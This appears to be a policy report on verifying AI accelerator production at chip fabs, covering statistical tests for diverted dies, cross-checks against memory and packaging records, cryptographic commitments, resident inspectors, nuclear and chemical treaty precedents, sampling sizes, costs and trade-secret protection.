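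False alarms also become frequent when inspectors make many comparisons. *Neutrino-based safeguards of CANDU spent fuel using superconducting detectors* (2023) calculates the average time between them by dividing the measurement time by the probability of a false alarm. With monthly checks and a 5% false-alarm rate, an honest fab would set off an alarm every 20 months on average, and a group of ten honest fabs would set one off every two months. If each alarm stopped production, governments would soon lose patience. A 1% rate would reduce this to one false alarm per fab about every eight years, but would raise the threshold to about 28,000 dies. It would be better to keep the 5% rate, let an alarm trigger extra sampling, and require physical evidence or repeated alarms before any penalty.

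Inspectors can also use a cumulative-sum test to detect small discrepancies that add up over time. Each month, they subtract a fixed allowance from the shortfall and add the result to a running total, resetting it to zero if it goes negative. They investigate when the total passes a limit. With the same two-point standard error, an allowance of 6,000 dies and a limit of 48,000, they would take about eight months on average to detect an operator hiding 12,000 dies a month. An honest fab would set off a false alarm about once in 28 years.

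*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) compared tests of this kind on simulated nuclear shipments. A test that analysed two types of data together detected diversion sooner than tests that analysed them separately. Inspectors at a fab could similarly combine yield with reject counts and HBM deliveries to packaging plants. However, the simulated thief diverted about one shipment in five, and a careful operator might steal much less often.

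The running total is also reliable only if errors cancel out over time. If the inspectors' estimate of yield is always two percentage points too low, the operator can hide 12,000 dies every month and the average shortfall will still be zero. Comparing each lot with earlier ones, as the car industry does, has the same weakness, because if a fab has understated its yield since monitoring began, the records of the earlier lots are false too.

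### How many missing chips should count as significant

The parties to an agreement also have to decide how large a loss the whole system must detect. The table shows three possible limits for the imaginary fab. The last column assumes that the operator steals 500 accelerator wafers a month and also understates the yield of the other 9,500 by two percentage points, for a combined loss of 26,400 dies.

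| Significant quantity | Two-die accelerators, at 90% packaging yield | Time to steal it at 15,000 dies a month | Time at 26,400 dies a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 dies | 4,500 | 3 weeks | 12 days |
| 100,000 dies | 45,000 | Nearly 7 months | Nearly 4 months |
| 1,000,000 dies | 450,000 | 5½ years | Just over 3 years |

A limit of 10,000 dies would require inspectors to catch one month of slightly understated yield, which they could do only with very good test data. A limit of a million dies would be generous, and by the time an operator reached it, the earliest chips would be old. For this fab, 100,000 dies looks like a reasonable starting point. That is enough for 45,000 accelerators, about 0.2% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. A limit on total computing performance would stay useful longer than a limit on dies, because newer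 dies are more powerful.

The limit has to apply to all the fabs a state could draw on. If seven fabs each diverted 15,000 dies in a month, the total would pass 100,000. Baker similarly argues that when accounting for AI chips, the margin of error in each check must be smaller than the total the parties will accept, because the margins add up. If the parties will accept 100,000 missed dies in total, inspectors can't allow that many at the fabs and the same again at packaging plants and data centres.

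A deadline for detection has to allow for both slow and sudden diversion. An operator taking 15,000 dies a month needs nearly seven months to collect 100,000, so monthly wafer balances with good inventory checks would probably reveal the theft in time. Understating yield leaves less margin for detection. The cumulative-sum test takes eight months on average to detect it, and by then the operator has hidden about 96,000 dies, just short of 100,000.

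A government could also expel the inspectors and keep everything. The imaginary fab makes 100,000 good accelerator dies every ten days, and the 25,000 accelerator wafers already in progress would yield 750,000 more even if the fab started no new wafers. The other parties would detect the expulsion immediately, so the useful deadline is for their response. They would have roughly nine weeks before wafers finished on the day of the expulsion became working accelerators, and less time for dies already in packaging.

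Any fixed limit will get harder to meet as production grows. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's shipments of wafers for AI accelerators should increase elevenfold between 2022 and 2026. At 60 dies per wafer, a two-percentage-point error in yield across the roughly 345,000 wafers TSMC made for the four big American designers in 2025 would be 414,000 dies, more than four times the limit of 100,000 a year. To stay within that limit, inspectors would have needed to know the average yield to within half a percentage point.

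## Checking production records against independent evidence

Inspectors would take most of the figures in the wafer and die balances from the fab's own records, so they would need to know which records are hard to falsify and what outside evidence should match the fab's figures.

### What a fab records for its own use

The most important record is in the manufacturing execution system (MES), the software that routes each carrier of wafers to its next step. The MES gives every lot a number and a recipe, logs when the lot enters and leaves each machine, and records whether engineers paused, split or scrapped it. The machines also keep their own logs. After the last layer, the testers produce a wafer map, which marks every die as working or failed.

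| Record | Declared figure it can confirm | How an operator could falsify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lot histories in the MES | Wafer starts, unfinished and finished wafers | Omit some lots or give them a false product name |
| Lithography logs | Number of exposures, and the mask used for each | Describe undeclared exposures as rework |
| Mask library records | Which designs the fab printed, and when | Keep a duplicate mask set outside the library |
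| Wafer maps and test results | Dies per wafer, yield | Record working dies as failures |
| Scrap records | Wafers and dies destroyed | List stolen wafers as scrap |

Because these records overlap, a careless lie is easy to find. Suppose an operator deletes one lot of 25 wafers from the MES. If each wafer needed 15 EUV exposures, the lithography logs still contain 375 exposures that belong to no lot, and the logs of the etching and measuring machines contain similar unmatched entries. To find them, inspectors should pick a random hour on a random machine and check which lots account for its activity. Picking random lots from the MES wouldn't work, because the deleted lot is no longer listed there.

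Managers who planned to cheat could write a program to remove the secret lots from every log before inspectors saw it, instead of editing records by hand. The records would then agree with each other. In a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, hiding 500 of them would make the machines look idle for about 1% more of the time, which the managers could easily explain as maintenance.

But engineers use measurements from recent wafers to adjust the machines, so the fab would still need the true data. It would have to keep two sets of records, and many employees would probably see the true set. Scher and Thiergart include employee interviews among their methods for inspecting fabs, and interviews may be the best way to learn about a second set of records. They are less likely to expose a wafer lot recorded under a false product name, because the lot can stay in every log and only a few people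 need to know what it really contains.

### Purchases, exposures and electricity

Baker proposes monitoring fabs' purchases to catch any that under-report their output. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare a fab's reports with customs documents and purchases by large cloud companies. They also propose a register of critical supplies, including photoresists, process gases, EUV masks and the blanks used to make masks.

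Blank wafers are the simplest of these to count, because every wafer start needs one and the supplier has its own invoices. However, fabs also buy blanks for tests, and a company with several fabs could quietly move some from an older plant. Chemical purchases are a less precise measure than blanks, because consumption varies with the recipe and some stock expires unused. Wasil and colleagues suggest financial records as another check, but warn that many purchases have other legitimate uses and that banking secrecy laws can block access.

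Mask orders can alert inspectors to new chip designs, though a new mask set may also be a duplicate of an old one. One set can print many thousands of wafers, so inspectors can learn almost nothing about output from the number of masks. TSMC also makes most of its advanced masks itself, so inspectors would have to get their figures from the companies that supply the mask blanks.

Electricity use is good evidence of whether a fab is running at all. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists it with satellite imagery as a way to verify that a fab has shut down. Electricity use is much weaker evidence of a little extra production, because a cleanroom needs air conditioning however many wafers are inside. If half of the imaginary fab's electricity use varied with output, 500 extra wafers a month would raise the total by 0.5%, and a warm week could raise it by as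 much.

Lithography exposures give a tighter limit. Suppose every wafer in the imaginary fab needs 15 EUV exposures:

50,000 declared wafers × 15 = 750,000 exposures a month

If the machines made 765,000, the fab might explain the extra 15,000 as rework. Even if none of the 15,000 were rework, they would be enough for only 1,000 undeclared wafers. Inspectors would therefore know that the fab processed no more than 51,000 wafers.

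Inspectors still wouldn't know which chips were on the wafers. The fab declares 10,000 accelerator wafers and 40,000 others, but making 20,000 accelerator wafers and 30,000 others would also take 750,000 exposures and 50,000 blank wafers. The extra 10,000 accelerator wafers would yield 300,000 good dies at a 50% yield, ten times as many as the 1,000 undeclared wafers could. If accelerator wafers needed one more exposure each than the others, the switch would add only 10,000 exposures, which the fab could also pass off as rework.

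SMIC shows how loose a limit based on wafers can be. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Most estimates put Huawei's actual output of Ascend chips in 2025 at under a million.

### Memory and packaging

HBM deliveries are stronger evidence of what a fab is making, because few products other than accelerators use HBM. If the imaginary fab made two-die accelerators with eight memory stacks each, like the B300, its 300,000 good dies a month would need 1.2 million stacks. An operator hiding 12,000 dies would have to get another 48,000 stacks without the memory company reporting the sale.

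For example, Epoch AI compares the estimated world supply of HBM with the amount that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used. In the last quarter of 2024, the four companies' chips left 36% of the supply unexplained, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. This matches reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung alone exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies that month. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter. Epoch AI advises caution in interpreting a single quarter, but an inspectorate with the suppliers' delivery records could have noticed the stockpiling much sooner and with more confidence.

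Stockpiled memory also weakens the check, because a state can use it to make chips without new deliveries. An Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so 7 million stacks would be enough for 1.75 million chips. Inspectors would need to verify memory stocks when monitoring begins, as they would the opening stock of dies. A state could also use another type of memory and accept slower chips.

Packaging plants provide another way to count chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, which would have left almost no room for secret accelerators. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to between 83% and 86%. Over the whole year, the unattributed 13% of capacity was about 84,000 packaging wafers, enough for more than a million large accelerators if each wafer holds 15. Epoch AI thinks this remainder was a mixture of unused capacity and chips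 from other AI companies. It can't separate the two from outside, but an inspector at the plant could.

Packaging and final testing take about two months, so when production is growing, comparing this month's HBM deliveries with this month's accelerator sales would produce a false discrepancy. Inspectors should instead follow individual lots from one plant to the next and allow for the memory lost in failed packages.

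These checks work best when the companies involved are in different countries. An operator trying to hide accelerators made by TSMC would need help from a memory company in South Korea or the United States, as well as a packaging line. A state that controlled its own foundry, memory company and packaging plant could order all three to report the same false figures. The checks would therefore become less reliable for China as its domestic supply chain grew.

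### Identifiers written into each die

In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Naci Cankaya proposes using the electronic chip ID (ECID), a permanent number that chipmakers write into a die during wafer test by burning tiny fuses. The number typically gives the die's production lot, wafer and position on that wafer. An inspector can later read it through four or five test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Cankaya infers that TSMC uses such numbers and keeps a record of them, but has no confirmation from the company.

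Nobody can restore a blown fuse. A smuggler could spoil a number by blowing more fuses, but replacing it with any number they chose would require removing the package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam. That would be very slow for thousands of chips, and a laboratory could look for signs of repackaging.

The numbers burned into each die could help with the most difficult problem in die accounting, because they connect a chip to its test result. If customs officers seize a working accelerator whose number matches a die listed as failed on the fab's wafer map, the fab has either understated its yield or lost control of its rejects. But inspectors would first have to find such a chip, and a state could keep all of them in a hidden data centre. A dishonest fab could also burn the same number into two dies, which inspectors would discover only if they found both.

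### Cryptographic commitments

Identifiers are useful only if nobody has altered the record of which ones exist. Cankaya worries about employees with access to TSMC's databases. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, for allegedly stealing secrets about the 2 nm process. Someone with similar access might erase chips from the production records.

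Cankaya's solution is for TSMC to publish a short fingerprint of the records, using a structure called a Merkle tree, or hash tree. A hash function turns any data into a number of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different number. For four dies, A to D, the tree works like this:

1. The fab writes a record for each die and computes its hash.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, then does the same for C and D.
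3. It joins those two hashes and hashes them again. The final number is called the root.
4. It publishes the root and keeps everything else private.

If an inspector later asks about die A, the fab supplies A's record, the hash of B and the combined hash of C and D. The inspector repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches the published root. The imaginary fab tests 600,000 accelerator dies a month, which requires a tree with 20 levels. Proving that the tree contains a particular die therefore takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a common hash function.

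If the fab later changes C's record from "working" to "failed", C's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. To hide the change, the fab would have to find a different record with the same hash, which a good hash function makes infeasible. The root therefore proves that the record existed in this form when the fab published the root. Each record should include a random number. Chip IDs follow a pattern, so without the random number, an outsider who received B's hash could guess B's record and test the guess by hashing it.

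The root can't prove that the record was true or complete. If a fab makes 1,000 dies and enters only 980, the tree built from those 980 is still valid. Cankaya mentions this possibility in a footnote but considers it somewhat contrived, because a government would have had to want secret chips, and to pressure TSMC without anyone noticing, before there was much reason to hide them. That is a reasonable argument about chips TSMC has already made, and a good reason to publish commitments early, but it doesn't hold once a licence is in force, because a cheating fab would then leave the secret dies out from the start.

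Commitments could still make it harder for such a fab to falsify its records. A licence could require a new root every day, covering lot movements and test results as well as chip IDs. The fab would then have to commit to its false records before it knew which lots inspectors would examine or which chips might turn up abroad. If a chip turned up and the fab couldn't prove that the chip's ID was in the tree, inspectors would have strong grounds for an investigation once they had ruled out that a smuggler had tampered with the ID.

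### Instruments that report directly to inspectors

Baker also proposes monitoring production with instruments on chipmaking machines or their power supplies. For a fab, the most useful version would probably be a counter on each lithography machine that recorded every wafer, the mask used and the time, and sent the data straight to the inspectors. This would provide the exposure limit without relying on the fab's logs. Both immersion and EUV machines would need counters.

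The imaginary fab makes about 25,000 EUV exposures a day. A counter that missed 1% of them would miss 7,500 a month, enough to make 500 secret wafers. A well-made counter should hardly ever miss an exposure, because each one is a separate event, unlike a weight or a level of radiation. Breakdowns are a bigger worry. If every counter failed for seven hours a month, the fab could run 500 wafers uncounted. A licence could require each machine to stop when its counter stopped, but operators would resist a rule that let a faulty sensor halt a machine they need to run almost continuously.

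An operator might also feed the counter a false signal or send wafers around it. Seals and digital signatures protect the data only after the counter has recorded them. To check the counter, inspectors could arrive unannounced, count the wafers entering a machine for an hour and compare their total with the counter's. They could also run their own wafer and mask through the machine to confirm that the counter identified both correctly. They would need to repeat these tests after every repair or software update. ASML's engineers service the machines, so inspectors could also compare the counter's data with ASML's maintenance records.

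Baker thinks that in-line instruments, combined with searches for undeclared machines, inspections for missing chips and a waiting period before chips are destroyed, could detect at least 90% of attempts to move many AI chips to undeclared sites. That figure is his judgement, based partly on how well similar methods have worked for nuclear treaties. Nobody has tested the instruments in a fab. He also estimates that inspections would be affordable, but this assumes that they can measure production without interrupting it. If they can't, he says, costs could be much higher.

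### How accurate outside estimates are

Analysts already estimate chip production without access to fabs, mainly from companies' revenue and assumed prices. A few companies have since published their own totals, which can be used to check the accuracy of these estimates. Epoch AI produced the outside estimates in the first three rows of the table.

| Chips | Outside estimate | Figure for comparison | Difference |
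| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million, from Nvidia | About 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million, from Nvidia | About 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 | 2.5 million at first | 1.4 million, from Amazon | About 80% too high |
| Huawei Ascend, 2025 | About 805,000, from SemiAnalysis | At most 200,000, from the US Commerce Department | Fourfold |

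Nvidia is probably the easiest case, since it publishes its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate of 148,000 A100 chips for one quarter in early 2022 has a range of 113,000 to 191,000. The number of chips is also easier to estimate than their total computing power. When Epoch AI revised its model of Google's chips, the number of units rose by about 5% but their computing power rose by 36%, because the newer chips had come into use faster than it had assumed. Rapid growth also makes timing errors more serious. Shipments of Google's chips, measured by computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, so an analyst who dated a batch one quarter wrong could make a large error.

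Estimates of Huawei's output differ much more, partly because they may count different things. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave Congress the official figure as an estimate of production capacity. Epoch AI suggests that this figure may cover only chips made entirely in China, without the dies and memory that Huawei had imported. A CSIS estimate relies on those imported dies. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports that, according to CSIS's government sources, Huawei has more than 2 million dies made by TSMC. These would be enough for a million two-die chips, of which about 75% would survive packaging.

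Definitions are less likely to explain how quickly official views changed. By December 2025, American officials thought Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware, while other reports suggested 600,000. The officials' estimate reportedly influenced the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary about it. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, had put China's output that year at only 1–4% of American production, a fourfold range.

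Some people who favour a simpler US–China deal, in which each country would destroy a share of its chips, think intelligence agencies could count the other side's chips to within about 5%. They expect normal business records to survive because countries wouldn't start hiding chips until late. Critics reply that public estimates for Huawei differ by far more than that, and they doubt agencies will do much better in the next few years. Agencies can intercept messages and recruit employees, which outside analysts can't, but the official figures for Huawei give little reason to expect them to get within 5%.

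An error of 5% would also matter. If a country declared 95% of its chips and destroyed 90% of those, it would keep 14.5% of its original stock, instead of the 10% it would keep after a full declaration. Five percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is about a million, more than twenty times the 45,000 accelerators that 100,000 stolen dies would yield. Outside estimates could expose a fab that hid half its output, but not one that hid a few percent. They would be more useful for checking a country's first declaration of the chips it already owns, since no inspector was there when the fabs made them.

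## Resident inspectors and the protection of trade secrets

A resident inspector works permanently at one plant, so the operator gets no warning before an inspection. Visiting inspectors always give some warning, though it can be as short as the two hours that enrichment plant operators have before they must open the centrifuge halls. A visit to a suspect fab could take much longer to arrange. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council must approve such "challenge inspections" by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block an inspection of its own fabs. States can also be reluctant to request one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that formal challenge inspections have historically gone unused when a great power backed the violator. A resident inspector can ask to see a wafer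 without anyone accusing a government.

### What an inspector could do in a cleanroom

Few people work inside a leading-edge cleanroom. Robots on ceiling tracks move wafers between machines in sealed carriers, and engineers follow production on screens elsewhere. Opening a carrier by hand would contaminate the wafers. A resident inspector would therefore spend much of the time in the control room and would need the fab's own machines to handle anything worth inspecting.

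To check the layout and the tool list, the inspectors would first walk through the fab with the building plans, measure the rooms and read the serial number on every machine. Baker proposes checks of this kind to find secret rooms and undeclared chipmaking machines, and Wasil and colleagues name hidden manufacturing capability as the way to defeat a fab inspection. Scher and Thiergart also want inspectors to confirm that a fab has the capacity it claims, which would require timing some of the machines as well as counting them.

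Resident inspectors could also track selected lots through production. Because production takes 11 weeks, too long to watch a carrier continuously, an inspector could pick 20 lots at random on the day they start and ask to see each one five times, at steps the fab can't predict. A sorting machine would open the carrier, count the wafers and read the number on each. This would catch an operator who swapped wafers or invented part of a lot's history. To find lots missing from the fab's list, inspectors should also pick carriers on the tracks or in the storage racks and ask what is in them.

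When the fab scraps wafers or dies, a resident could check their numbers against the list, send a few for testing and watch the rest being crushed. Residents could also seal the mask library, the store of rejected dies and any idle machines. Because they could check the seals every day, they would know to within a day or so when someone broke one.

Resident inspectors would also get to know the staff. American nuclear inspectors take safety allegations directly from plant employees, and a fab engineer might tell a familiar inspector about a second set of records. But an engineer seen talking to an inspector could be fired or, in some countries, imprisoned. If inspectors interviewed randomly selected employees every month, an informant wouldn't stand out.

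### What watching alone can't reveal

An inspector watching a lithography machine could not tell which chips it was printing, because the wafers are inside closed equipment and recognising a disguised accelerator requires close examination of the die. Watching a tester is no more informative, since the results for each die appear only as data. The inspector also cannot tell from the cleanroom floor which company will receive the chips.

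Electronic door locks record who enters each part of the building, so the operator would also know where every inspector was and could send secret lots by another route. The imaginary fab has about 5,000 carriers in progress at any time, too many for a few inspectors to watch. Having inspectors on site would mainly allow them to take samples and test records without notice, and most detection would have to come from those checks.

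### Three precedents

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and had about 150 of them in 2022. According to the NRC, they visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and sometimes inspect at night or on weekends. So private companies have run complicated plants for decades with government inspectors inside. But these inspectors work for the companies' own national regulator, and they look mostly for mistakes that the operator also wants to avoid.

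The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, let each country station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of an official history, describes how Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet inspectors watched one at Magna, Utah. The inspectors monitored the exits day and night and patrolled the fence, but they could not enter the plant. This arrangement, called portal monitoring, let each country check the other's output without seeing how the other made its missiles. The later START I treaty also provided for continuous monitoring of some sites.

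Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants. According to Wasil and colleagues, they tour the plant, draw up an inspection plan, examine the plant and then review its records. The length and thoroughness of the inspection depend on which of three schedules, or risk lists, the plant's chemicals are on.

| | US nuclear plants | INF missile plants | Chemical plants |
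| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sends the inspectors | National regulator | The other country | International organisation |
| Presence | Permanent, at least two per plant | Permanent, up to 30 per plant | Visits |
| Access inside | Yes | No | Yes, with limits |
| What they look for | Safety problems | Banned missiles leaving | Undeclared or misused chemicals |

Fab inspectors would have to work inside the plant, because that is where they can trace a wafer's history, and many of them would be foreigners looking for deliberate cheating. No existing inspectorate combines these features. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules suggest a way to save effort. Fabs that make covered chips could have resident inspectors, while those that make only phone processors could have unannounced visits, as long as instruments on their lithography machines kept sending data between visits.

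### Why missiles are easier to stop at the gate

Baker proposes portal monitoring at fabs to detect undeclared chips going out and undeclared machines coming in. The machines are much easier to detect, because an EUV machine is about the size of a bus and guards at a gate could hardly miss one.

The INF inspectors had the same advantage, because they could ignore anything too small to contain a missile stage. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet inspectors observed every one that left, but they had to measure the cargo only if it might be as large as the first stage of an American Pershing II missile, which was 3.68 m long and 1.02 m across, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At first they used a tape measure and a fixed rod.

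An 800 mm² die weighs about 1.4 grams before packaging. The 12,000 good dies a month that the imaginary fab could hide by understating its yield would weigh about 17 kg and take up seven or eight litres. Employees could take them out in coat pockets over a few weeks. To stop this at the exits, inspectors would have to search every bag, parcel and waste bin, and probably every person. Tracking the dies inside the plant would be better, because each one there still has a recorded position on a numbered wafer.

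An operator could ship most hidden chips without smuggling them, by putting undeclared accelerator wafers in boxes labelled as phone processors. The imaginary fab ships about 2,000 carriers' worth of wafers a month. The Americans had a similar problem at Votkinsk, where the plant still made the SS-25, a legal missile whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. Both missiles left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars. Their second stages differed in length by 20 cm, so the Americans negotiated the right to X-ray the railcars and measure what was inside. They could also choose eight missile canisters a year to be opened.

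Two chip designs can differ only in their circuits, which can't be seen from outside the box, so fab inspectors would depend even more on opening boxes. Eight openings would be far too few. If one box in ten held the wrong wafers, eight random checks would have a 57% chance of finding at least one, and if one in a hundred did, the chance would be only 8%.

### How many wafers to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the wafers is misdeclared. Each randomly chosen wafer has a chance of 1 − *f* of being honest, so *n* checks all miss the violation with a probability of (1 − *f*)^*n*. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one misdeclared wafer, inspectors need this many checks:

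*n* = log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *f*)

If 1 wafer in 100 is misdeclared, about 229 random checks give inspectors a 90% chance of finding at least one. Baker's version of the formula behind this figure also multiplies by the number of times a year that inspectors must repeat the checks. The formula allows for picking the same item twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every misdeclared wafer they check. If they would notice only half, they should replace *f* with *f*/2, which roughly doubles the number of checks.

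| Misdeclared wafers | Checks for a 90% chance, if every check recognises a violation | If half the checks do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 45 |
| 1 in 100 | 229 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,301 | 4,604 |

If the inspectors can't tell an accelerator from a phone processor at all, no number of checks will help.

The number of checks needed depends on the share of wafers that are misdeclared and hardly at all on the size of the fab. For a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month, 229 checks a month are enough, or about eight a day. Inspectors could make fewer checks by sampling only the wafers declared as products other than accelerators. If an operator hides 500 accelerator wafers among the 40,000 declared as other products, 1 in 80 of those wafers is misdeclared, and inspectors need about 183 checks.

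How inspectors choose the wafers matters more. An operator would probably misdeclare whole lots of 25 wafers. If 1 lot in 100 were misdeclared, inspectors who checked every wafer in nine lots would examine 225 wafers but have only about a 9% chance of finding a misdeclared lot. They should instead take one wafer from each of 229 lots. They must also choose the wafers themselves, from a list the fab has already committed to and from the carriers they can see, because an operator who helped choose would steer them towards correctly declared lots.

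### Inspection effort and cost

In 2023, Baker roughly estimated how much work it would take to inspect the world's AI chips in data centres and compared this with the work of the IAEA's nuclear inspections.

Baker assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, and that they might be hidden among 2.5 billion. According to the sampling formula, inspectors would then need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year for a 90% chance of detection. By comparison, the IAEA verified 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimated that its inspectors examined another 140,000 items. Baker also assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On the deliberately pessimistic assumption that AI chips accounted for the whole world economy, these interruptions would reduce world output by 0.006%, compared with an estimated 0.002% for nuclear inspections.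 Baker calls these extremely rough approximations.

Some of the assumptions look dated. One reference point for the size of a violation was Google's PaLM model, which the company trained on about 6,000 chips over two months. Today's chips are much faster, so fewer might be enough for a violation. However, the figure of 2.5 billion chips is still far more than exist. With the 20.2 million leading chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the same formula gives only about 460 to 4,650 checks a year, or about 46,500 if 1,000 chips were enough for a violation.

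None of this gives the cost of monitoring a fab, and Baker noted only that the main chipmakers each reported fewer than 20 modern plants. Staffing gives a better idea. If each of the 229 monthly wafer checks takes two hours, the checks would occupy about three inspectors. Keeping two people at one post day and night takes about ten more, so a fab with three such posts would need just over 30 inspectors in total, close to the number allowed at Votkinsk. Until recently, a US reactor site received only about 2,000 hours of routine inspection a year, according to *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*. A single two-person post at a fab would require nearly nine times as many hours.

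Stationing thirty inspectors at each of two dozen fabs, roughly the number Shavit counts worldwide, would take 720 people, about seven times as many as the OPCW has enforcing the chemical weapons ban. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so salaries would total $58 million to $94 million a year. Housing, travel and equipment could easily double or triple this. In the first winter at Votkinsk, the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of furniture and equipment in one month, and the contractor's staff of 23 included medical assistants and chefs. Still, a few hundred million dollars a year is under 1% of the $45 billion that SK Hynix had planned to spend on two memory plants.

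Finding inspectors would be harder than paying them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that senior machine-learning engineers can earn many times an inspector's salary. A fab inspectorate would need process engineers, who presumably earn less, but TSMC and its suppliers also want to hire them.

Inspections would also cost the fabs money. If inspectors destroyed every wafer they sampled, the hypothetical fab would lose about 0.5% of its output. Even a nondestructive check can ruin wafers if it delays them, because some steps must follow the previous one within hours. Inspectors should therefore sample where wafer carriers already wait, and use destructive tests only on wafers that look suspicious.

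### The danger to trade secrets

Foundries would object most strongly to what inspectors might learn. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state may believe that the openness needed to prove compliance makes it less secure. They consider this the central political problem for some of the AI agreements they study. In a fab, inspectors could infer how the process works from the tool list and learn from the customer list who is planning new products. The figure inspectors most need is yield, which is also among those a foundry guards most closely.

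The theft of TSMC's 2 nm secrets shows how trade secrets can leak through a former employee. Chen Li-ming had worked in yield engineering at TSMC before joining the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier to TSMC. From late 2023 to the first half of 2025, he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, including details of the etching equipment used for 2 nm chips. The material was photographed and copied so that Tokyo Electron could improve its machines and win more orders, according to prosecutors quoted in Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The judge thought Chen mainly wanted to improve his performance at work, the broadcaster WOKV reported. TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities in July 2025.

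In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. It fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.7 million), though the company could have the fine suspended by paying the same sum to TSMC and the treasury. Two of the engineers appealed, and Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected their appeals on 30 July (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). The other two had not appealed, so all four sentences are final, according to 吳 (*快訊／台積電4內鬼最終局！主謀陳力銘判囚10年...陳韋傑關6年*, 2026). Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology reached anyone else.

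A foundry could cite this case against admitting inspectors. If trusted employees leaked secrets for well over a year before TSMC noticed, a foreign official who carries a camera and reports to a government might do much more damage. The threat of prison might not deter the official, because international inspectors commonly have legal immunity similar to a diplomat's. The host country could expel them but probably not prosecute them.

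However, the leak came from people the company had hired, and 30 inspectors would add little to the number of people who already have access. Fabs also admit engineers from equipment suppliers, who know what is valuable. Chen's material was about how to etch a wafer, whereas an inspector needs to know how many wafers there are and which masks printed them.

The enrichment industry suffered a far more damaging theft. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs, left for Pakistan in 1975 and used them to build the country's enrichment programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

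Khan's case, though he wasn't an inspector either, shows how a leak could undermine the agreement itself. Stolen centrifuge designs helped other countries build plants that no inspector knew about, and stolen process recipes could help someone build an undeclared fab. The recipes would be less useful than Khan's designs, because a fab also needs lithography machines that only one company makes. But a rival that already has a fab could use stolen recipes at once, so the owners of the most advanced fabs would risk the most by letting inspectors in.

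### Ways to limit what inspectors learn

**Managed access** is the Chemical Weapons Convention's term for letting inspectors into a site while hiding what they don't need to see. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. A host that hides something must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. In a fab, the company could blank out temperatures, gases and timings on a machine's screen but leave the lot and mask numbers visible.

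An operator could hide a secret lot behind the same covers. The Convention lets the host limit how many buildings inspectors enter, but the inspectors choose which ones. A fab licence could apply the same rule to wafers. Inspectors need to see fewer than 1 wafer in 200 to make 229 checks, so the company could keep the rest closed without weakening the sample. Managed access works less well for yield, because the company can't cover up a figure that inspectors need.

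**Vetted or third-country inspectors** would reduce the chance that a rival's spy gets in. The host could reject individuals, and no host would have to admit an official from a country with a competing foundry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties use inspectors from the other party 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties are about ten times as likely as bilateral ones to rely on an institution's inspectors. They argue that findings from a neutral body are harder to dismiss as political. Neutral staff would be especially useful in Taiwan, whose authorities would be very unlikely to accept inspectors from Beijing.

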